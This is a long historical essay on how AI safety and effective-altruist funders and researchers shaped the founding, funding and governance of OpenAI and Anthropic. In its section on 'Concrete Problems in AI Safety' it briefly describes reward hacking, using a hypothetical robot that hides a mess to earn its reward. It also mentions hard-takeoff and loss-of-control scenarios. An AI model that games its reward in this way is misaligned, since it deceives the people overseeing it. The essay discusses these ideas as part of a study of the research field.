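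Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was widely read in the rationality community, attacked this plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong danger. They assumed that somebody would be able to use a superintelligent AI, but in his view the hard problem was building one that anybody could control.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who moves faster by skipping the tests. Dr. Good can win only if he has a large lead, perhaps because the best researchers understand the danger and join him. But if he publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download and run them at once, so the least careful developer determines how soon an AI is switched on.

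Alexander's case depends partly on how quickly AI improves. He accepted that if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, there would be many AIs of similar strength, and OpenAI's model would make sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. A balance among many AIs would then have no time to form, and tests on the weak version would be a poor guide to the strong one. He cited evolution as evidence, since early humans took millions of years to evolve, but the move from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more.

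Alexander was less convincing about the danger the founders feared most. He argued that governments would restrain a company that grew too powerful, and that even if Google took over the world, this would be nothing compared with human extinction. The comparison is fair if extinction is reasonably likely, but he did not show that it was. Someone who thought a permanent dictatorship was much more likely could accept his reasoning and still side with OpenAI.

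The criticism reached the founders on 2 January 2016, when a correspondent whose name is withheld in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Within an hour, Sutskever replied, summarising the argument accurately and largely accepting it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" to his email.

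Alexander probably did not change the plan much. Altman had written in June 2015 that the group would need to keep discussing what to open-source, and his proposed bylaws already restricted dangerous releases. The founders' private position was more cautious than Altman's promise in the Levy interview. OpenAI later acknowledged the exception publicly, saying on its mission page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

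The dispute is a reason to be careful about saying that the AI safety community founded OpenAI. The founders took much of their account of the danger from the community, but one of its best-known writers thought their strategy might make the danger worse. He wrote that he hoped they knew something he did not, and suspected that the project was an "act of desperation" by people who saw the race speeding up.

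### "Concrete Problems" and the safety researchers

None of OpenAI's founding researchers was known mainly for work on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published in June 2016, shows the circle from which OpenAI later recruited safety specialists. It was written by Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley; and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

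The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. The authors divided the subject into five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because going straight through is faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it should not cover the mess up or close its eyes.
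- Scalable oversight: it must learn what its owner wants even though the owner has no time to check every action.
- Safe exploration: it can try out new ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office, and it needs to recognise the difference.

These problems do not require a superintelligent machine. A researcher who thought Bostrom's scenario was fantasy could still study reward hacking in a video game and publish the result at an ordinary machine learning conference. This made the subject easier for outsiders to accept, but it also made their acceptance weaker evidence that they shared Bostrom's concerns. Someone could work on the cleaning robot because it was a useful engineering problem and have no opinion about human extinction.

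The paper's list of four institutions also exaggerates its authors' independence. Amodei, along with Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, had advised Altman on his posts, and Christiano had co-written a 2013 paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky. Still, Google Brain and two leading universities employed these authors for their technical ability, and Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning, so the paper was more than a product of MIRI's circle.

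Amodei joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016, and Christiano was there by 2017. They and other OpenAI researchers wrote the 2017 RLHF paper with Legg. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI and took its board seat that same year. Amodei and Olah later left with others to start Anthropic.

By January 2018 OpenAI's safety team also had some say outside research. Altman was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to raise money. He told Musk that members of the team had many concerns about it and that he wanted their support before going ahead. Musk opposed the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Altman had dropped it by March. The team may have helped stop it, but Musk's opposition would have been a serious obstacle anyway.

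### Musk's lawsuit as evidence

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He later sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early corporate investor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk accused the OpenAI side of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble a rival.

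On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that the verdict form required them to stop at that finding, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding two days later. Musk said he would appeal, but by 10 August he had not filed a notice of appeal in this case. The remaining claims, mostly about competition, were then in mediation.

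Before the trial, the judge declined to throw out the claim that OpenAI broke its charitable promise. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk (3)*, Musk said he donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge called the evidence unclear. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts those donations at $38 million.

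The emails make it doubtful that Musk treated either openness or nonprofit status as a fixed principle. In November 2015, before the launch, he suggested that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Six weeks later he agreed with Sutskever that OpenAI need not share its science. Both messages suggest that the founders cared more about who would control AGI than about openness or nonprofit status for its own sake, though neither proves what OpenAI promised Musk as a donor.

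That question of control nearly broke up the group in 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control and said he would soon give it up. In their September letter, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the proposed structure could let him become the kind of dictator OpenAI existed to prevent. They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

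## The 2017 Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. As part of the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy already funded groups that studied AI risk, including the Future of Humanity Institute, and it explained in unusual detail what it hoped to gain from supporting a group that was building AI.

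### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning because of the grant's unusual size and structure. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote the account, and both the investigator and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. It is therefore reliable on the grant's terms, but neither party had much reason to include anything that would embarrass the other.

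OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, so it could spend the money on any part of its work. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for close study of future policy problems and for good basic research. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same terms in its own record.

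OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy thought that general support would probably do some good, but it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It also acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. An unrestricted grant would help pay for that work too.

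Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The laboratory also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Vicarious, another company, might have, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it preferred a working relationship with an important laboratory to funding one line of research.

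Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but it was also betting that one board seat would give it some influence over the organisation.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI as widely as possible, and it listed Scott Alexander's essay against that plan among its sources. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, and it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself. Two years earlier, Karnofsky had commented on Altman's blog posts about the danger of AI. Open Philanthropy therefore chose a laboratory whose leaders already shared its concerns.

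### Legitimacy as a goal

Open Philanthropy expected leading AI laboratories to be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, helping to shape policy if transformative AI seemed close, and "raising the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk".

Open Philanthropy thought the partnership could increase the amount of safety work done outside OpenAI by giving that work more legitimacy and improving career options for leading thinkers who wanted to do it. Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

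This was a sensible way to build a field. Researchers avoid subjects that their colleagues find silly, so useful work can go undone. Shane Legg had said in 2011 that the main obstacle to research on AGI risk was cultural, and a funder who believed in the risk had good reason to try to remove that obstacle.

However, even if the plan worked, its success would not show that the field deserved its new standing. Open Philanthropy wanted a leading laboratory to take alignment research seriously, so it gave OpenAI $30 million and sent its own executive director to argue for the research every week. One would expect OpenAI to support alignment work in those years if the research was very good, but also, to roughly the same extent, if it was mediocre and the funder was persuasive.

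OpenAI asked about money for safety research before the grant, which suggests that some people there already wanted to do it. But an organisation that needs money will naturally ask a donor for the kind of project the donor likes to fund.

The grant does not invalidate all later evidence from OpenAI, because its leaders had other donors and could have disregarded Karnofsky's advice. OpenAI's spending on alignment after the grant ended is better evidence than its spending while Karnofsky was overseeing safety. A decision by a company that Open Philanthropy had never funded or advised would be stronger evidence still.

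### The disclosed ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its account that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The technical advisers' role may have mattered more to the decision than the shared house, which is the detail people remember. Open Philanthropy wrote that it relied "in large part" on these advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading organisations, and it consulted its advisers again before making the grant. At least two of them worked for OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether they stood aside from the discussions. Theirs was not an outsider's opinion of OpenAI, though it may well have been right, since the people who know a laboratory best often work there.

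Open Philanthropy saw the closeness partly as an advantage, because it expected the informal relationships between the two staffs, and their both having offices in San Francisco, to help them talk productively. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* argues similarly, about its grants in general, that investigators sometimes know potential grantees personally and that banning such grants would rule out some of the best opportunities. Investigators must instead report relevant relationships to the people who decide on the grant. AI safety was such a small field in 2017 that a strict ban might have left Open Philanthropy with few experts to consult and few groups to support.

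In August 2017, five months after it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing these disclosures by default. It also removed most of the old ones from its website because it thought some of them intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, where people had already discussed the relationship in public or where readers needed it to understand the case for the grant. Since that August, readers can't infer from a missing disclosure that a grant involved no personal ties, so the OpenAI disclosure doesn't show that the grant was an exception.

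Disclosing a tie lets someone without it discount a recommendation or get another opinion. This works less well when the person with the tie also makes the decision. In 2017 Karnofsky and Cari Tuna gave final approval to Open Philanthropy's grants. Tuna could have refused the OpenAI grant, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether Karnofsky had left the decision to her.

Disclosure also does not make related opinions independent. Amodei and Christiano had chosen to work at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund it, but these choices largely reflect the opinion of one household rather than three separate endorsements.

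### Hoffman's criticism

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) disputed a remark that the seat had been cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something more valuable in exchange for the seat, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. He called this "mutual validation".

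Hoffman worried that people who came to the subject later could be misled. A donor might see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its work on AI safety and take this as an endorsement. If the same donor saw that Open Philanthropy also funded other safety groups, such as MIRI, and that these groups had not spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems, the donor might mistake the silence of one funder's grantees for agreement among experts.

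The 3% is the weak point in his argument, because OpenAI never received the $1 billion. Based on figures OpenAI (2024) published, the nonprofit raised roughly $135 million in all, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22% of the total. The nonprofit's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show $130.5 million in donations from 2016 to 2019, which would make the grant's share 23%.

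| Year | Donations ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

OpenAI began 2017 with less than $3 million. If the first $10 million arrived that year, as the schedule implies, it made up 30% of the year's donations. Without it, and with no replacement, the nonprofit would have been about $3 million in the red at the end of 2017 and about $18 million in the red at the end of 2018. Other donors might have given more, or OpenAI might have spent less, but these sums show that the money mattered. Reliable money was especially useful in late 2017, when Musk withheld his funding during the quarrel over control and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries.

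Like Open Philanthropy, Musk had a record of funding AI safety. He gave OpenAI between $38 million and $45 million, according to published estimates, so he and Open Philanthropy together supplied between 50% and 56% of the money it raised as a charity. Jaan Tallinn, who had also funded AI safety, was among the new donors OpenAI welcomed when it announced that Musk was leaving the board.

By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He recalled readers elsewhere complaining that MIRI had received only about $500,000, a sixtieth as much. One year's instalment was about ten times the 2015 budget of either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with the size partly because OpenAI had other donors, and it did not like to provide too high a proportion of any organisation's funding. By this standard,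 a well-connected AI laboratory had a stronger claim to a large grant than a small safety group with few other donors.

### The replies in 2017 and later

Several commenters replied to Hoffman's post. One pointed out that a pledge of a billion dollars is different from a billion dollars in the bank, which the tax filings later confirmed. This commenter also suggested that the three years might be a trial, after which Open Philanthropy would continue the funding if the collaboration proved valuable.

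Hoffman replied to the point about the pledge that if $30 million was a lot of money to OpenAI, then the funder had substantially expanded an organisation that he thought was increasing the risk from AI. The criticism is therefore that the grant either bought association with OpenAI and endorsed it, or made a dangerous laboratory bigger. The actual figures make the second charge more serious. But that charge assumes OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, which someone who thought a careful laboratory was better than leaving the field to Google would not accept.

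A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone closely connected to both organisations, asked why OpenAI would need an endorsement when it had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted. The commenter also objected that Hoffman treated the matter as a contest for status and assumed, without evidence, that supporting one group meant slighting the others. These are fair objections to his account of OpenAI's motives, but they do less to answer his worry about how later donors would read the grant, because donors can take a grant as an endorsement even if nobody intended it as one.

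If OpenAI already had plenty of prestige, the prestige would mostly have passed from OpenAI to the safety field, as Open Philanthropy had said it wanted. One commenter guessed that the funder might prefer to give its larger grants to more conventional groups so that people would take AI safety seriously.

Karnofsky defended the grant years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place would have been. He also said the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so people should not judge it only as a way of making OpenAI bigger. Karnofsky had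 firsthand knowledge of the grant, but he was also judging his own decision.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter from the funder's side gave a more specific defence, after reviewing correspondence from 2016 and speaking to Karnofsky. The commenter was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, but thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. OpenAI's tax filings are consistent with this, as its reserves were thin in both 2017 and 2018. The commenter added that Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but "no worries if not". This suggests that he wasn't desperate for the money, though it does not show how easily he could have replaced it.

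Others thought the money mattered less than the people. One commenter guessed that staff with EA motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The commenter did not blame the grant for most of those careers, but thought it had served as a vague endorsement of working there. Nobody in the discussion had a good way to measure either effect.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over the next four years. One forum user took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Another was less impressed, because the computing power companies used for training was growing by about 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 amount.

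Anyone who defends the grant by crediting it with promises like this cannot also cite OpenAI's investment in alignment as external validation of the research. If OpenAI invested because Karnofsky was on its board, the grant was a success, but the investment is poor evidence that outsiders independently came to value the research. If OpenAI would have made the same investment anyway, it is better evidence about the research, but the grant achieved little.

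### The review and the end of the money

Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally every year and in more depth before deciding whether to renew it. It would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one. It did not promise to publish these reviews, and none is known to have been published.

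A forum user who searched for a review of the grant found neither a review nor any later grant to OpenAI, and took the lack of a renewal as a sign that OpenAI had failed the test. The tax filings suggest another explanation. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, and donations to the nonprofit fell from $33.6 million that year to $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021. Even a funder that was pleased with OpenAI would have had little reason to give another $30 million.

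It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved because there is no public review. The commenter from the funder's side said that he had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is generally hard to prove what one director changed. Another forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check it. Boards normally keep their discussions private, so the silence is not suspicious in itself. But Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly by the influence it expected to have, which is the part outsiders know least about.

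### The seat after Karnofsky

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board after the grant money ran out. The filings in ProPublica's collection list him as a director every year from 2017 to 2021. His share of the votes shrank as the board grew from four listed directors in 2017 to at least nine in 2021, though not all nine served for the whole year.

Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their relationship when he joined the board.

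Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board the same year. People have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Her appointment preserved a link between the board and people close to Open Philanthropy, but she no longer worked there and had no formal duty to represent it.

By November 2023 several other directors had left, leaving six on the board: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology entrepreneur who had made his fortune at companies including Facebook and Quora. On 17 November D'Angelo, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive.

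The directors had the legal authority to do this. OpenAI's for-profit arm was by then valued at $80 billion to $90 billion, but the nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors had signed agreements that put the charitable mission ahead of profit. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz explained in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024) that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its purposes. Going by public reports, Aprill and colleagues thought the board had acted responsibly, whether or not it was right about Altman.

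The evidence that the directors were trying to make AI safer is mixed. The New York Times reported that some of them thought Altman was too focused on expansion at the expense of safety. Toner had also clashed with him over a research report she had co-written, which described how the release of ChatGPT had led competitors to rush and bypass internal safety reviews. But Toner said the board's decision was about its ability to "effectively supervise the company", not a wish to slow down OpenAI's work. That is a complaint about honesty and oversight, which a director could make without having any opinion on human extinction.

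Microsoft, which owned 49% of one of the for-profit companies, quickly hired Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Aprill and colleagues noted that many of them had a financial interest in the company's valuation, so the letter was weaker evidence about his conduct than the number of signatures suggested. Altman returned within a week. OpenAI's tax filing for the year records $3,720 in pay for Emmett Shear, who had briefly replaced him.

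Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the directors had apparently lost their seats for trying to do their jobs, which suggested that the nonprofit was subordinate to the business it was supposed to control.

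Toner's seat may have been decisive in Altman's dismissal. Four of the six directors voted for it, so the vote could have been three to three if someone loyal to Altman had held her seat. It's less clear how much the grant contributed, because Toner was not Open Philanthropy's delegate and neither D'Angelo nor Sutskever owed his position to the funder. The majority also could not make its decision last. DeepMind's founders spent years trying and failing to get legal protection against Google, but even with legal control, OpenAI's directors lost to the staff and investors on whom the company depended.

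After November 2023 no one on OpenAI's board had an obvious connection to Open Philanthropy, so the company's support for alignment work in the next few years was a somewhat freer choice than it had been in 2017. It was still an insider's choice, because Altman had believed in the danger of AI before he founded the company.

The separation ended in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the board. He was one of the two OpenAI researchers who were advising Open Philanthropy and living with Karnofsky at the time of the grant. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as an independent director of the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit that still controls the company. In corporate governance, "independent" usually means that a director does not work for the company and has no large financial interest in it, so a director from the AI safety community can qualify.

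Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now sees a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the committee that oversees safety and security because he thought OpenAI could still do a great deal to address the risk. He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

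## Anthropic: founders, early investors and control

Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, names seven founders. Financial Express lists them as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Some accounts also count Ben Mann, who wrote the 2019 essay about being an effective altruist, but the prospectus does not. All seven founders it names had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy while he was there. Anthropic therefore began with closer ties to the AI safety community than DeepMind or OpenAI did.

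### The departure from OpenAI

The founders say they left OpenAI because they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, Vox reported in July 2023. OpenAI declined Vox's request for comment. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders were concerned that OpenAI under Sam Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely.

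Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* describes the cause more loosely, as disagreements with OpenAI's executives over how AI should be built. These could have been about safety, but also about which research to pursue or who should be in charge.

The founders stood to benefit from the first explanation, because they were starting a competitor and OpenAI's early emails show how much a reputation for doing the right thing helps a laboratory recruit. However, their concern about safety predated the quarrel. Amodei and Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and Amodei had worked on the 2017 RLHF paper.

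Anthropic (2021) cited both papers in its first funding announcement, in a list of research the team had already done. The list also includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. The founders had helped make OpenAI's models much more powerful and planned to keep building large models at the new company, so it is hard to think of them simply as OpenAI's cautious wing.

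Distrust of OpenAI's leaders may have mattered as much as any technical question. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman questioned Sam Altman's motives in 2017, and four directors dismissed him in 2023 over a complaint mainly about honesty and oversight. People who think AI could be catastrophic have good reason to care who runs the laboratory, so a safety dispute can easily become one about power.

Some of the founders came from outside the safety community. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI as a research consultant while a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Brown was one of OpenAI's first 20 employees and, after leaving, returned in 2018 to lead research engineering. Olah received $100,000 from Peter Thiel's foundation at 19 to do independent research. The grant links him to a funder of DeepMind and OpenAI but is weak evidence of his views on risk.

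### The first two rounds

Anthropic announced its Series A, its first large sale of shares to investors, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then running FTX, led the Series B, which raised $580 million in 2022.

The announcements name eight investors between them.

| Investor | Series A | Series B | Tie to EA or AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
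| Jaan Tallinn | Led | Took part | Long-standing funder of AI safety |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Took part | Not named | Main funder of Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Took part | Took part | Nonprofit funder with roots in EA |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Not named | Led | Major EA donor |
| Caroline Ellison | Not named | Took part | EA; ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm |
| Nishad Singh | Not named | Took part | EA; senior engineer at FTX |
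| James McClave | Took part | Took part | None well documented |
| Eric Schmidt | Took part | Not named | Funds AI safety research, but not known as an effective altruist |

Six of the eight named investors had clear ties to EA or the AI safety community, including those who led the two rounds. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in, and the Series A included unnamed "others", so the table can't show exactly what share of the money came from the community. Most of it probably did, given who led the rounds.

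The donors who were funding AI safety research also provided Anthropic's first capital. DeepMind's first investors and OpenAI's launch donors had been more mixed.

### Why early money mattered

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its prospectus as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The first two rounds, which totaled $704 million, made up about 0.5% of that.

This percentage understates the early investors' importance. In July 2023, after Google had invested, Vox put the total Anthropic had raised at $1.45 billion, and the first two rounds made up almost half of that. Anthropic had released the first version of Claude, its language model, earlier that year, so the community's money paid for much of Anthropic's development from a plan to a working product.

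Early investors also got far more of the company for each dollar. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, gives the Series A valuation as $623 million. The investors' $124 million bought about 20% of Anthropic if that figure includes the new money, or about 17% if it doesn't. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November 2026, the same sum would have bought less than 0.01%.

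The holders of Series A shares also had the right to elect a director. In July 2023 that director was Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. The board had four members, so the Series A investors had chosen a quarter of the directors after supplying less than a tenth of the money Anthropic had raised.

The first investors also agreed to the rules that later ones inherited. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that the Series A documents already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would begin to elect directors in 2023. This plan was already in place when Google and Amazon invested billions. The founders probably proposed it, and the first investors may have contributed only their consent, but that was valuable because investors who wanted only a return might have refused or asked for a lower price.

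Much of this influence was temporary. Tallinn told Äripäev that several funding rounds between 2021 and 2025 had substantially diluted his investment firm's stake. The trust that replaced the committee was due to gain the right to fill Muehlhauser's seat.

### The FTX stake

FTX paid about $500 million for its shares, which would be roughly 86% of the Series B. Amodei has said that the shares carried no votes. This fits the board that Vox described in 2023, which had a director for the Series A holders and another who had led the Series C, but nobody for the Series B. The largest early investor therefore had very little formal power over the company.

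After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold the Anthropic stake to repay customers and other creditors. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, reports that the stake was about 8% and that institutional investors paid $884 million in 2024. The largest buyer in that sale was an arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The sale covered only about two-thirds of the shares, and the estate sold the rest later that year for about $450 million.

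A government's investment fund took over much of the stake that an EA donor had bought. The sale had little effect on control, because the shares had no votes when FTX held them. It also didn't undo what the original investment had paid for. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced the Series B, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee. The company planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large experiments.

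### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law does not make directors answerable to the public if they fail to weigh that purpose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who own no shares in the company, is Anthropic's attempt to fill that gap. In 2023 Anthropic changed its charter to give the Trust a special Class T share, which cannot earn its holder any money but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect was to rise over time and as Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before taking certain actions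 that could significantly change the business.

Anthropic expects the trustees to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme cases. For example, the trustees could make sure managers have a reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks when they would rather release it first. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

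The Trust took most of the allotted time to get its board majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Kingston answered "Kinda" when asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

Critics in the AI safety community doubted that the Trust could use its power against the company's owners. Anthropic had included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, because it considered the design an experiment that might need repair. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the company had not published the details, and argued that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

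That criticism was fair given the information available at the time. If stockholders can abolish a check on their own power, its strength depends on how hard it is for them to agree to do so. Anthropic said the required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained seats, but outsiders could not judge how much protection this gave without knowing the thresholds.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and Anthropic's executives can't veto their choices, though CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* notes that the trustees consult the company.

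| Trustee | Served | Background and known ties |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation and former White House official; once a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–24 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; former OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–26 | Head of Evidence Action, a global development group |
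| Zach Robinson | 2023–26 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supports EA causes |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January–August 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice and head of the Carnegie Endowment |
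| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard |

Vox observed in 2023 that the first group seemed to draw disproportionately from one social movement. Christiano, Robinson and Shah had all worked for or advised organisations at the centre of EA or AI safety, and Matheny had worked at one of the field's oldest institutes. The board that chose them included Muehlhauser, so some members of the community were choosing others to oversee a company the community had helped to finance.

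The four trustees appointed since then are known for their work in national security, law, economics and physics. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, citing Fortune, reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. He joined Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah, the only founding trustee left.

The newer trustees can judge Anthropic more independently of the safety community. If Bernanke and Stubbs defended an expensive safety measure, their support would be better evidence of its value than Christiano's, because he had believed in the danger of AI for years. But they may find it harder to tell when a measure is inadequate. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the present Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

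Christiano has had a formal role in overseeing both Anthropic and OpenAI. He was a trustee of Anthropic within a year of its charter change, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Few people have spent a career on alignment and would also be acceptable to a frontier AI company as an overseer.

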